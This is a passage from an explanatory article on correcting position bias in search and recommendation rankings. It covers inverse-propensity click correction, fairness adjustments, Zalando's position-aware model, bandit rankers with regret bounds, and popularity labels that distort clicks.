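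A site can estimate the probability that users look at each place by swapping items between places. If the same item gets 50 clicks per 100 users in the top place and 30 in the second, 60% as many users look at the second place as at the top. Correcting clicks therefore still requires some randomisation, but much less than ranking items by shuffled clicks alone.

In *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020) proved that the corrected average is unbiased regardless of how the earlier rankings were produced, as long as users have some chance of looking at every item. In their simulation of a shared ranking of 30 news articles, estimates based on raw clicks kept an average error of about 0.25, while the error of the corrected estimates approached zero. When the first users were all right-leaning, the corrected estimates recovered once the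 mix of users was balanced.

The simulated conditions suited the method, because about 20% of users looked even at the last place. Corrected clicks become very noisy where few people look. To estimate a relevance of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05, a site needs about 200 users if 60% of them look at the item, 1,500 if 10% do and 16,000 if 1% do.

### What correction does to λ

Correction also changes what the degree of personalisation does. Consider again the two groups that disagree mildly, with relevances of 0.5 and 0.4 in group A and the reverse in B. With raw counts and fully separate lists, both groups ended up with their own favourite on top in only 53% of runs. With corrected counts this always happens in the end, for any λ above 0, because each group's own clicks have more weight in its list. What λ determines is how long it takes:

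| λ | Users until each favourite's lead outgrows chance |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Never, because the two items tie |
| 0.1 | About 27,000 |
| 0.5 | About 760 |
| 1 | About 150 |

If the groups have the same tastes, two separate lists again take about twice as long as a shared one.

When all users see the same list, correcting the clicks finds the order that suits the average user, which may suit a minority badly. Morik and colleagues give an example in which 51% of users want only the ten right-leaning articles and 49% want only the ten left-leaning ones. A perfectly corrected shared ranking puts all ten right-leaning articles first. With the attention curve from their simulation, those articles then get 1.8 times as much attention as the left-leaning ones, although demand for them is only two percentage points higher.

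Separate lists would solve this problem, but Morik and colleagues keep one list and add a bonus to the score of any group of articles that has had less attention than its relevance warrants. They prove that the imbalance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of users. In their simulations, the ranking became only slightly less useful to readers.

### Correction at Zalando

Dividing clicks by small or badly estimated probabilities gives unstable results, so Dzhoha and colleagues used a different correction at Zalando. They gave the ranking model each item's position as an extra input during training, so that it could learn how much of an item's clicks came from its position. When the model ranks items for a customer, it gets the same default position for all of them, so differences in their scores don't come from position. The model personalises rankings using each customer's past clicks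 and purchases, and was trained on data from 250 million sessions.

In an A/B test over several weeks, the average popularity of the top six items fell by 5.7%. The share of the catalogue that accounts for the first tenth of all interactions grew by 3.1%, for example from 1,000 products to about 1,031. For the first nine tenths, it grew by only 0.5%. Customer engagement and financial results did not change significantly.

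These effects are small, which suggests that position bias explained only part of the popular items' advantage, or that the model removed only part of the bias. In tests on past data, a stronger correction that relied more on position cut popularity by 15% instead of 4%, but ranked relevant items about 3% worse. After Zalando introduced the milder version for everyone, the skew of popularity fell by 2.5%, though Dzhoha and colleagues warn that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous. Later rounds of training could add to the effect, since each new model learns from clicks on a less skewed list.

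### Rankers that plan their exploration

A site that explores at a fixed rate keeps losing clicks after it has learned what it needs to know. A bandit ranker explores a lot at first and less as its estimates improve. *Bandit Learning to Rank with Position-Based Click Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents two such rankers, each with a personalised version and an "equal treatment" version, which uses one ranking for all types of user.

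GreedyRank shows the t-th user an experimental order with probability 1/√t, and otherwise the order that currently looks best. That means about 200 experiments among the first 10,000 users (2%) and 2,000 among the first million (0.2%). The experiments rotate every item through every place. After its starting phase, UCBRank adds a bonus to each item's estimated relevance instead of running separate experiments. The bonus shrinks as the item collects data, so a little-tested item ranks high until the data show that it is less relevant. Both rankers continually estimate how much attention each place gets and divide clicks by that estimate.

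Zhou and colleagues measure regret, the number of clicks lost while learning. For both versions, regret grows at most in proportion to √t × ln t for GreedyRank and √(t × ln t) for UCBRank. The average loss per user therefore goes to zero, unlike under a popularity ranking, where regret grows linearly.

The regrets of the two versions can't be compared directly, because the personalised version is measured against the best order for each type of user and the equal-treatment version against the best single order. In the example of two groups with opposite tastes, a shared ranker with no regret still gets 8 fewer clicks per 100 users than separate lists would.

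Personalising a ranking can add very few clicks when users have similar tastes. Zhou and colleagues tested their rankers in simulations based on click rates for five advertisements in a Tencent search engine, with men and women as the two types of user. At those rates, showing everyone the best single order earns about 8 fewer clicks per 100,000 users than showing each gender its own best order. The equal-treatment version of GreedyRank had lost 387 clicks after 300,000 users and 461 after 600,000, while UCBRank had lost 238 and 249. Personalising the order could have added only about 48 clicks over 600,000 users.

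Personalisation also makes learning more expensive. Suppose that learning one list costs √t clicks over t users. Two equal groups with separate lists then cost 2 × √(t/2), which is 1.41 times as much. With opposite tastes, the better match makes up for this within a few dozen users. With the Tencent click rates, it would take about 27 million. (Zhou and colleagues' bounds rise faster with the number of types under equal treatment, but these are upper limits, and they include the cost of learning how common each type is.)

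When each person gets their own list, many users leave before the site has learned anything about them. Exploration on these users loses clicks that the site can recover only by using the results for others. Contextual bandits do this by sharing results between users with similar features, at the risk described earlier that a rare kind of user gets recommendations suited to a common kind. Ermis, Ernst and colleagues (2020) describe two such rankers, built at Amazon, in *Learning to Rank in the Position Based Model with Bandit Feedback*. The rankers correct for position, and the team tested them on simulated data and in live experiments with customers.

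### When popularity itself attracts clicks

All three remedies assume that an item's relevance doesn't depend on its past clicks, which may not be true if users can see the counts. Suppose a "bestseller" label raises the leading item's relevance by 0.15. In the two-item example, the worse item then has a relevance of 0.55 while it leads, against 0.50 for the better one. Perfect correction estimates both values accurately, so the worse item stays on top. Shuffling the order doesn't help either, because the label moves with the item.

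To find out which item people would prefer without the label, the site has to hide the label from some users or assign it at random, as the news experiment did with like counts. Giving each group its own list and label limits a false bestseller to one group, but each group can then get its own false bestseller.
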